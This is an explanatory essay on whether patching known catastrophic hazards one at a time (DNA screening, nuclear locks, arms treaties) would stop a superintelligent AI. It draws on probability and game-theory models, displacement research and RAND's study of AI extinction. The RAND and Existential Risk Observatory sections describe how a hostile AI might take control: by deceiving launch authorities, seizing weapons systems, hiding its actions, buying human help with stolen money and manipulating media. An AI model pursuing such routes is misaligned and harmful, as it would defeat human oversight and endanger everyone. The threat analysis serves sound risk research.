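# Does Patching Known Catastrophic Risks One at a Time Protect Against a Highly Capable Adversary?

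## What does it mean to patch a catastrophic risk, and against whom?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills people on an enormous scale or does lasting damage to civilisation, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an advanced AI. Governments and companies mostly work on such risks one at a time. Companies that make custom DNA check customers' orders, armed forces fit locks to nuclear weapons, and software companies fix the flaws that researchers report. The designers of these measures usually had a human attacker in mind. Researchers disagree about whether these measures combined would also protect a society from an attacker far more capable than its defenders, and the attacker they discuss most is a superintelligent AI.

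DNA screening shows why the answer depends on the attacker. A laboratory that needs a particular stretch of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the supplier screens the order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and considering whether the customer looks suspicious, then fills, delays or rejects it. American suppliers used to do this voluntarily, but on 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. Recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that screen every order above a minimum length, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy takes full effect in October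 2027 and does not bind private buyers.

This probably helps against a lone attacker with laboratory training. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects the new US rules on synthetic DNA to make misuse harder. He also hopes they will push suppliers to screen all their customers, which would make dangerous sequences harder for such an attacker to get.

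Screening DNA orders would only inconvenience a determined government, which can build its own synthesis facility or instruct a company on its territory to fill the order. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts 15 countries that developed biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. The British and American programmes began decades before any company sold DNA to order.

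The dispute is over what screening would do against a superintelligent AI. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, objects that the policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and leaves open other ways of making dangerous pathogens. That gap matters little if the attacker doesn't know the other ways or lacks the skill to use them, but it matters a great deal if the attacker knows all of biology better than the people who wrote the policy.

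### Hazards, patches and routes

A *hazard* is a specific means of causing catastrophe, such as an engineered pathogen or an unauthorised nuclear launch. A *patch* is a measure that closes or weakens one identified hazard or flaw. Because a hazard or flaw must be identified before it can be patched, patches tend to follow demonstrations. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus chemically, and describes American screening practice as the product of "a progression of reactive steps" by the government and private bodies.

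A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an attacker do what a system's designers meant to prevent. Patches have vulnerabilities too, including the screening that suppliers do. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts that researchers reported a flaw in suppliers' screening software in October 2025, and that the screening companies shipped fixes before the researchers' paper appeared.

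A *route* is a sequence of steps by which an adversary could reach a catastrophic goal. One hazard may involve several routes. For example, a group that wants a pathogen might try to make it, buy it or steal it, and screening affects only some of these. A society is *robust* if catastrophe stays unlikely even when an adversary chooses the most damaging route open to it, so good average performance is not enough.

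### Three claims about what a patch achieves

Someone who says that a patch works might mean that it lowers total risk, that it lowers the risk from a particular adversary, or that enough patches like it would make a society robust. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

Some arithmetic helps. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, imagines a civilisation in which N people each have the means to end it, and each has the same independent probability P of doing so in any given year. The median lifetime of that civilisation, meaning the number of years after which its chance of having survived falls to one half, is

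median lifetime = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a one-in-a-million annual chance for each, the formula gives a median lifetime of 231 years. A patch that takes the means away from half of them would be excellent, because it would cut N to 1,500 and double the median lifetime to 462 years.

Adding a single hostile AI with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, a figure Sotos uses for a machine much more murderous than any human, reduces the median lifetime without the patch to about 12.8 years. The patch, which removes the same 1,500 biologists and leaves the AI untouched, raises that to about 13.1 years. The patch still halves the risk from biologists, but the AI now accounts for about 94% of the total risk. It therefore adds only about four months to the median lifetime, compared with 231 years when there was no AI.

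Sotos draws a different lesson from his formula. He estimates that such a machine is equivalent to adding about 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each, and he thinks a world with that many capable people is closer and more likely than a murderous AI. The model is crude because it treats everyone as independent, holds P constant from year to year, and uses values of P that nobody has measured. But it does show that the value of a patch depends on who else could cause a catastrophe.

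Robustness is a separate difficulty because it depends on the best route an attacker has left. Suppose there are three routes to the same catastrophe, with chances of success of 50%, 40% and 10%. An attacker who picks among them at random succeeds a third of the time. If defenders close the 50% route completely and the attacker still picks among all three at random, the success rate halves to about 17%. For an attacker who always finds the best route, it only falls from 50% to 40%. If the defenders also missed a fourth route with a 60% chance of success, an attacker able to find it succeeds 60% of the time both before and after the patch. ChinaTalk makes the same point about screening, where a system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically when one competent attacker finds the gap.

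A fall in attempted attacks by individuals would be decent evidence that a patch reduces the risk from individuals, but very weak evidence of robustness against a highly capable adversary.

### Which catastrophe?

The outcomes also differ in severity, from mass death to collapse to extinction, the death of everyone, and a patch may prevent one but not another. Mass death is the most familiar. Hendrycks and colleagues put the toll of the Black Death at 200 million people, which they equate to four billion today, yet the societies it struck eventually recovered. Sotos uses "collapse" to mean a profound loss of technological capacity, for instance to a level at which a civilisation could no longer communicate between the stars.

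Loss of control to an AI is harder to place on this scale. It means that an AI system, rather than any human institution, determines what happens, and that people cannot reverse this. It might involve killing but need not begin with it.

Writers define existential risk differently. Sotos uses "existential threat" for both collapse and extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia in which everyone is still alive. Two people can therefore agree that a patch reduces existential risk while thinking of different events.

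Gronvall, for example, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would cut deaths in a pandemic whatever its origin. Neither would stop an AI that gained control through computer networks, money and persuasion. Locks on nuclear weapons guard against an unauthorised launch, which could cause mass death and perhaps collapse, but an AI whose goal was to run the world's industry might have no reason to start a nuclear war. A sealed refuge with decades of food could conceivably prevent extinction, though it would save very few people.

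### Four kinds of threat

Nature and accidents can do enormous damage. Sotos gives the examples of a large asteroid and of the smallpox virus that undid the Aztec civilisation. Accidents count even when they happen inside a weapons programme. In 1979, dozens of residents of Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, died of anthrax. The authorities blamed bad meat, but investigators found that the cases lay downwind of a military plant, as Hindustan Times recalls. But neither nature nor an accident can study a defence and plan around it. An asteroid does not change course because we track it. Pathogens do evolve resistance to drugs, but without planning, so defenders can often watch it happen and respond.

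Small groups and individuals can plan, and a few of them want to cause a catastrophe. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the attack killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States infected 22 people and killed five. The gap between what Aum wanted and what it achieved is the main reason to think that patches work against small groups. Such groups are short of skill, money and time, so one more obstacle may be enough to stop them.

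The number of people who could clear the obstacles is uncertain. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, while Sotos suggests as a proxy the roughly 180,000 people who wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. AI could raise either number. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter for compulsory screening, signed in June 2026 by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The American senator Ossoff (2026) quotes the letter's warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will erode. The evidence so far is mixed. Language models frequently gave novices incorrect advice in a 2025 laboratory study, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of an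 analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND. Newer models may give better advice.

Unlike small groups, states have laboratories, budgets, trained staff, secrecy and, in a few cases, nuclear arsenals. No patch on commercial suppliers will stop a major power that is willing to spend. But a government has territory and a population to lose, so other governments can deter it and bargain with it, and a contagious weapon may spread back across its own border. These pressures, rather than a lack of means, are mostly what restrains states.

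An AI far more capable than its defenders would plan, search and invent much better than they do. Sotos uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a system might combine the reach of a state with a small group's indifference to retaliation, and it might find routes that no human has considered. But it could not affect the outside world without some connection to it, and even then it would have to start with the machines, materials and people that already exist. A terrorist who uses a language model as a helper is a different threat, because a person still has to carry out the work, and the obstacles that hold people back still offer some protection.

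No existing system is an adversary of that kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the non-profit METR that show fast progress, which is becoming harder to measure. Yet METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Existing systems are formidable in narrower fields. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

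### Make the tools safe, or prevent the adversary?

Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that the danger lies in the tools an intelligence can reach. He observes that Stalin, who was not superintelligent, could kill a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and that he could not have done so in Switzerland. Sotos would therefore assume the worst about whoever holds the tools and limit what the tools can do. His model is the control of American nuclear weapons, which he calls inevitably flawed but continually refined, and which has worked so far. He believes this approach could work even against a superintelligence, partly because some of the things it would need take time to make.

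Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, reject that last step. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, they argue that even with DNA screening, a superintelligence would find some route nobody had secured, quite possibly one that nobody can anticipate today. They grant that screening and better cybersecurity would make the world a little more secure, but they disagree with Sotos about whether any feasible amount of such work would achieve robustness. They think it almost surely would not, so they want to stop a rogue superintelligence before anyone creates it.

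## How far have the best-known hazards been closed?

Nuclear weapons are a fair test of how far patching can go, because defenders have worked on them for longer than on any other man-made hazard of this size. A government that owns such weapons wants them to fire when its leader gives the order and at no other time. American rules therefore forbid leaving one person alone with a weapon or a launch console. Many American weapons also contain a *permissive action link*, a lock that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, chiefly to weapons stationed in allied countries in Europe, where a mutinous officer or a host government might have seized one.

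Code locks on nuclear weapons only stop people who lack the code. In the United States, the president alone can order a launch, and no other official has to agree. An attacker who can't break the lock might still convince the president, or the officers who advise him, that enemy missiles are on their way. Not every nuclear state has adopted such locks, and Britain has relied on the discipline of its submarine crews instead.

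Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. This is good evidence that the controls work against thieves, mutineers and mistakes, but weak evidence that they would work against a highly capable adversary, because none has tried.

### Promises about launch, and limits on weapons

A newer worry is that governments will hand part of the launch decision to software. So far they have responded with promises. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle. Russia joined neither statement. None of these promises came with inspections, and it is hard to see what inspectors would look for, since an officer who has only a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is still formally in control.

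The American, Chinese and Russian leaders could have gone further at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) summarizes their joint text in four points: the United Nations needs reform, the world needs more refined fuel, international courts should stay out of the signatories' affairs, and nuclear war is bad. None of these points covers human control of nuclear launches. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) does report Trump saying that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good.

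Arms treaties limit how many weapons there are to misuse, and this protection weakened in 2026. The New START treaty had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles each, with on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. It expired on 5 February without a successor, leaving the two countries with no formal arms control treaty between them for the first time since the 1970s, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* A few Cold War agreements survive, including a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, but they address miscalculation and misread signals and don't limit arsenals.

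Informal arrangements have not filled the gap. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. Kommersant denies that the two sides have even a tacit understanding. Russia offered to keep the old limits for a while, but Washington did not want to cap its arsenal while China's grows. China refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. France has announced that it will enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing the size. The Shenzhen declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but gives no date, and The Korea Times reports that Putin admitted nobody would have to comply.

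Even when New START was in force, its limits covered only 3,100 warheads across the United States and Russia, about a quarter of the roughly 12,000 that exist. A treaty like this can make a nuclear war less destructive, but it does not make weapons harder to steal or leaders harder to fool.

### Who has to screen DNA orders?

DNA screening is at a much earlier stage. Even Gammack, a seller of synthetic DNA, calls it largely an honour system in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He explains that a supplier that skips the checks may win business that a careful competitor turned away. He adds that comparing orders with known threats becomes less reliable once AI can redesign a sequence while keeping its dangerous function.

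The case for checking orders has grown stronger as knowledge has become easier to get. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. But a person with the knowledge still needs the material, and a supplier can refuse to provide it.

The United States has gone further than most countries. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 in the four years since 2022, though their list includes bills, a letter and a press release. The policy of November 2026 has more force than most of these. According to NTI, certified suppliers must keep records for at least eight years and report flagged orders. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in a customer's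 own laboratory. These machines must block any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Large gaps remain. Gronvall points out that the rules cover new machines but not the many already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which must write the standards and test the software, will get enough money to do the job.

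Elsewhere the rules are mostly drafts or advice. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. Members of Austria's upper house were still debating the proposal in October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). New Zealand's bill has stalled in cabinet because the coalition parties disagree, according to the University of Waikato's *The use of AI in biotechnology is changing faster than the rules*. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) classes both the EU and New Zealand as adopters, which seems premature because neither has passed its law.

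Britain's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers of synthetic DNA to verify the customer's identity on every order and to have customers update their details every 18 months, as Epstein and colleagues describe, but suppliers are free to ignore it. France now lists synthetic DNA alongside natural pathogens in its public health code but has never told suppliers how to screen, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. There is no binding global standard, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* observes that the scrutiny an order gets can depend more on where the buyer places it than on how risky it is.

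### How much does screening catch?

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. The share of orders screened is probably higher, because some suppliers may screen without advertising it, and Mehta and Hopkins say that major suppliers commonly screen. They estimate that American buyers make up 30–40% of the world market, and that a rule binding every supplier that sells to the United States could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders. China is the largest market without national guidance and, according to ChinaTalk, has about 34% of the world's suppliers. BGI, one of the biggest, says it follows the industry's voluntary standard.

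Suppliers that do screen also miss risky orders. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent risky material to an invented customer. They also cite studies in which AI-redesigned proteins escaped detection, which led major suppliers to update their methods.

Even Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, isn't aiming for complete closure. Its targets for 2030, set out in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

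If the world only just meets these targets, and the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, then 560 of 700 suppliers would screen and 504 would do it well. The other 196 might fill a dangerous order.

Monrad and colleagues' answer to this is "strategic ambiguity", which means that policies and public disclosures should leave enough uncertainty that a bad actor can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A buyer who has to guess then has a 28% chance of picking a weak supplier and a 72% chance of alerting a good one. This deters a small group that fears arrest, but it is much less effective against an adversary that can work out which suppliers are weak.

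### A hazard nobody has built yet

Patches usually follow a demonstration of the hazard. The proposed limits on mirror life are an exception, because nobody has made the organism they are meant to prevent.

Many of the molecules of life can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

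In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists argued in Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence emerges that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support work towards that goal. They thought the ability to make them was at least a decade away, and some of the group had been working towards it.

This is about as well as patching can go, because specialists foresaw a hazard and asked their colleagues to stop before anyone had built it. But the proposal is not binding. It has a good chance of working on today's laboratories because the few that could attempt the project depend on grants and on the good opinion of other scientists. An adversary that needs neither would have no reason to comply, and anyone can now learn from the warning that the hazard is possible.

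### Could an AI kill everyone with these hazards?

Suppose that all this failed and a hostile AI got hold of the worst weapons available. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked what would happen next in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, gives his own account of it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

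His team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which people commonly regard as existential threats.

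Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the team concluded that firing all of them would most likely leave survivors. There are too few warheads to target everybody or to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team did consider pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disease would have to kill 99.99995% of them. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100%, and that an AI could arrange for them to spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be reaching the communities that isolated themselves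 once they understood what was happening.

Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. That is less than the mass of plastic people make every year, but an AI would still need an industry on roughly that scale to produce that much gas. Such an industry would be hard to hide from inspectors looking for it.

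In two of the three scenarios, extinction remained possible, though very difficult to cause. The hypothesis holds mainly because of the word "conclusively". Vermeer writes that it would be very hard for an AI to kill us all, but that "it is not absurd to say it could".

He lists four things the AI would need. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch equipment or chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. And it would have to keep operating without human support, because the killing would need to continue after society had collapsed. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

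If that is right, the defenders' task is easier than the word "robust" suggests, because removing any one of the four capabilities would be enough. Locks and screening mostly limit the AI's control of physical systems and have little effect on its goals or its ability to persuade. Vermeer grants that someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally.

His advice is to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict potent greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance. He also supports AI safety research but opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Most of these measures patch one hazard at a time. The team thought that even the whole nuclear stockpile would not cause extinction, but fewer warheads would mean fewer deaths in a war and more people left to cope with whatever came next.

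### Extinction is a high bar

Soon after RAND published its study, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that nothing would confine an advanced AI to the three fields RAND had examined. It thought RAND's method was poor because the researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves.

This objection weakens the general claim, since three cases can't show that no dangerous scenario exists. Whether anyone can foresee a more capable attacker's plans also remains an open question. But the objection is weaker against RAND's specific findings. The Observatory didn't propose a fourth way of killing everyone, and part of RAND's reasoning would apply to one, because any method would have to reach remote islands, polar stations and submarines at sea, and keep working after the economy behind it had collapsed. RAND's conclusion is less certain as a result,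 but nobody has shown it to be false.

The Observatory's other objection is more serious. An AI that wanted power would not need to kill everyone, because conquerors seldom do. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Those deaths were roughly 0.01% of the population, a share equal to about a million people worldwide today. RAND had instead asked whether killing 99.99% of people would be enough to cause extinction, and found that it would not.

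The Dutch case makes conquest look easier than it often is. The Dutch army had already lost more than 2,000 soldiers in five days of fighting, German troops were deep inside the country, and their commanders were threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians, about 0.09% of its population, to German bombing in 1940 and 1941 but fought on, with the sea between it and the German army. Conquest depends less on the number of deaths than on whether the losing side thinks resistance is hopeless and whether the winner can occupy the country.

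An AI would therefore need robots or people to enforce its will. The Observatory suggests that it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges to hire people, or use the media to manipulate what people believe so that they never resist. The Observatory admits that these ideas are speculative, but they are less demanding than RAND's scenarios because the AI would not have to reach every community before somebody stopped it.

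RAND's finding about sudden extinction still holds despite this objection, but it is no longer reassuring, because an AI already in control could take decades to cause extinction. Isolated communities would lose most of their protection, since the AI would have time to search for them. It would no longer have to hide its actions, and it would already control the physical systems it needed. Loss of control would not necessarily end in everyone's death, because the AI would still have to have extinction as a goal and be able to operate without people.

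Measuring by control also changes what RAND's nuclear findings mean. The full report considers three ways an AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used and treats two as serious risks: deceiving the people with authority to launch, and gaining unauthorised control of the weapons systems. The Observatory points out that RAND declined to call these risks existential only because it expected people to survive a nuclear winter. An AI seeking power might need only one nuclear explosion, or a believable threat of one.

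### If every patch were complete

If defenders finished the whole list, every nuclear weapon would have a lock that nobody could pick, and arsenals would be a tenth of their present size. Every DNA supplier in the world would screen perfectly. No laboratory would work on mirror bacteria, and inspectors would watch every plant that could make the potent greenhouse gases. Small groups would then find mass killing much harder, fewer accidents would turn into catastrophes, and all three of RAND's scenarios would be harder to bring about.

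A president could still give a lawful order based on false information. A scientist could still alter an existing organism, since, as Gronvall notes, there are many ways to change DNA without synthesising it from scratch. DNA synthesis screening doesn't stop these methods or pathogens that arise in nature. Defences against any pathogen, whatever its origin, would be a different kind of measure. An AI that took control by the means the Observatory suggests would not need to use a warhead, a virus or a chemical plant.

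The fixes would also have to last. New START was in force for 15 years and then lapsed, with no successor agreed. A later American administration can revise the screening policy, and NTI notes that the testing behind it depends on available funding. An adversary with no deadline could wait for a treaty to expire or a budget to be cut, or could pay for lobbying to bring either about.

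## Does a blocked attacker switch to another route?

An attacker who finds one route blocked may give up or try another. Terrorism researchers call this switch *substitution*, and criminologists call it *displacement*. Natural hazards cannot switch, so a patch can protect well against one of them but do almost nothing to stop an attacker who can choose another route.

### A sum and a maximum

Suppose that each year a town has a 3% chance of a disastrous flood, a 2% chance of a wildfire and a 1% chance of an earthquake, all independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 5.9%, which is close to the sum of 6%. A dam that rules out the flood halves the total risk to about 3%. It lowers the total by almost the same amount whether or not the town has also protected itself against wildfires.

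Suppose an attacker will make one attempt to destroy the town and can choose among three routes, with a 30%, 28% and 25% chance of success. The attacker picks the best route available, so closing the 30% route lowers the risk by only two percentage points, to 28%. Closing the 28% route as well still leaves a 25% chance, five-sixths of the original risk.

In general, with n hazards or routes whose probabilities are p₁ to pₙ:

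risk from small random hazards ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

risk from an attacker who chooses = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

An attacker whose best route is blocked can switch to the next best, so the patch lowers the risk only by the gap between the two, whereas removing one of several hazards that add together lowers the total by that hazard's full size. Blocking any other route has no effect while the best one remains open. A patch can still do a lot when one route is far better than the rest. If three routes have success chances of 30%, 5% and 2%, blocking the best cuts the risk from 30% to 5%, a reduction of five-sixths.

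Using the maximum assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt. If the routes are independent and failure has no consequences, an attacker who tries all three original routes in turn has a 62% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the best route lowers this to 46%. The patch now reduces the attacker's chance of success by sixteen points instead of two, but only because that chance was much higher to start with.

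Real attackers also pay for what they do, in money, effort and the risk of arrest. Let a success be worth V to the attacker, and let route i cost cᵢ to attempt. The attacker strikes only if, for at least one route,

V × pᵢ − cᵢ > 0

If V is 100, the three routes offer expected gains of 30, 28 and 25. If each attempt costs 27, closing the 30% route changes little, because the next route's gain of 28 still exceeds the cost. Closing the 28% route too leaves a gain of only 25, so the attacker does not attack. The risk drops from 28% to zero even though one route is still open. But if an attempt cost only 10, the defenders would have to close all three routes to get the same result. Whether an incomplete set of patches works can therefore depend on how much an attempt costs the attacker.

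### Terrorists and metal detectors

In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist Walter Enders compares terrorist groups with firms. Both have scarce resources, and he expects a group to move to a similar kind of attack when the one it uses requires more resources. The best-known test of this is the installation of metal detectors in American airports in 1973. The economist William Landes found in 1978 that far fewer hijackings followed.

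Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) compared metal detectors with three other policies adopted by 1986: better security for American embassies, the Reagan administration's tougher laws on terrorism, and the American air strike on Libya. They used an interrupted time series, which tests whether the number of incidents after a given date differs from the number expected from the earlier pattern. They found that metal detectors were the most successful of the four.

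*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but that kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. The paper examined six policies using quarterly data on several types of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988. Its method, vector autoregression, estimates how the number of attacks of each type depends on recent numbers of every type, so it can detect when one type rises as another falls.

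The patch worked against the hazard it targeted, but some attackers switched to other routes. It is harder to say whether people were safer overall. According to the US National Science Foundation, Todd Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, recorded incidents may have fallen but the human toll was greater.

The evidence is limited because we can't observe 1973 without metal detectors, and they weren't the only change that year. That February, the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute hijackers or send them back. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of research on counter-terrorism, reports almost no high-quality evaluations and says only that terrorists may have shifted to other attacks after metal detectors were introduced. The studies are fair evidence that some terrorists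 switch, but they don't reliably show what share do.

### Displacement is common, but not the rule

Ordinary crime provides many more cases. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder in a particular setting, for example with better locks or street lighting. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which keeps the evaluations on its website, 102 of the more than 200 evaluations had looked for displacement or its opposite. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each of the 574 observations in those 102 evaluations was consistent with either effect.

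Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of the observations. In 27% they found the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, where crime also fell in places or categories that the measure did not cover. When crime was displaced, the amount tended to be smaller than the amount the measure had prevented.

This is strong evidence against the belief that blocking one crime merely causes another. The 26% is a share of observations, not of crimes, so it does not mean that a quarter of criminals switched. Researchers also look for displacement where they can measure it, such as in neighbouring streets, so they would probably miss a burglar who switched to telephone fraud.

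Diffusion of benefits is encouraging, but much of it probably depends on offenders not knowing exactly what is protected. A thief who knows only that the police have put cameras somewhere in the district may avoid the whole district, but one with a map of the cameras would avoid only the streets that have them.

British payment card fraud suggests that professional fraudsters switch more readily. According to *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010), fraud in shops fell as expected after British banks replaced signatures with PINs, but criminals kept cloning British cards and used them at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud that doesn't require the physical card also rose much more than the banks had forecast. These criminals had several routes to the same money, and the other routes needed similar skills. This is only one case, but it is a better guide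 than burglary to how an attacker who searches for gaps would behave.

### Where to put the defences

Defenders can try to plan for the switch using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who must divide protection among several targets and an attacker who sees the result and strikes one of them. An earlier report with the same title (Bier, 2005) sets out the policy lessons.

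In the model, an attack on target i succeeds with probability pᵢ. The defender can spend money to lower pᵢ, but never to zero. A successful attack is worth aᵢ to the attacker and causes the defender a loss of dᵢ. The attacker picks the target with the largest aᵢ × pᵢ. The defender knows each dᵢ but can only guess at each aᵢ.

Securing one target too well can increase the defender's expected loss by pushing the attacker toward a more costly one. Suppose a successful raid on a power station would cost the defender $10 million and one on a warehouse $1 million, while the attacker values them at 4 and 3 on its own scale. If a raid has a 30% chance of success at the power station and 10% at the warehouse, the attacker's expected values are 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so it raids the power station. The defender expects to lose $3 million. If the defender removes some of the warehouse guards,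 raising the chance of success there to 50%, the attacker's expected value at the warehouse rises to 1.5. The attacker switches to the warehouse, and the defender's expected loss falls to $500,000.

This advice applies only where the route left open is much less harmful, since nobody would leave a route to a pandemic open as a decoy. But patching a moderately harmful route may push an attacker towards a worse one. Bier warns that protection can lead terrorists to methods that are harder for them but more lethal.

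When different organisations guard different targets, they can easily overlook this switching, because each counts an attack that moves elsewhere as a success. Bier suggests that when the US Postal Service made its mail more secure, some of the risk may have moved to private carriers such as Federal Express. In the model, separate defenders generally spend more in total than a single defender would and do worse overall, because some of their spending only diverts the attacker from one defender to another. Something similar could happen between agencies that each patch their own catastrophic hazard.

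Protecting individual targets is even less worthwhile when there are many of them. If one attack is coming and there are 10,000 equally likely targets, each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being attacked, but guarding it costs the same as if there were only a few. Beyond some number of targets, a single defender who weighs costs against losses does best to guard none of them. Bier calls defending large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task". In her example, an expensive technology makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those above 100 storeys. Society gains very little from it if attackers are content to hit a 99-storey building instead.

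How far this carries over to catastrophic risk depends on how many good routes there are. A country has thousands of bridges, but there may be only a handful of known ways to kill a billion people, and some of these share a requirement, such as a particular material. An attacker blocked by one DNA supplier has hundreds of others to try, but restricting a rare ingredient that every version of a weapon requires could block all of those versions.

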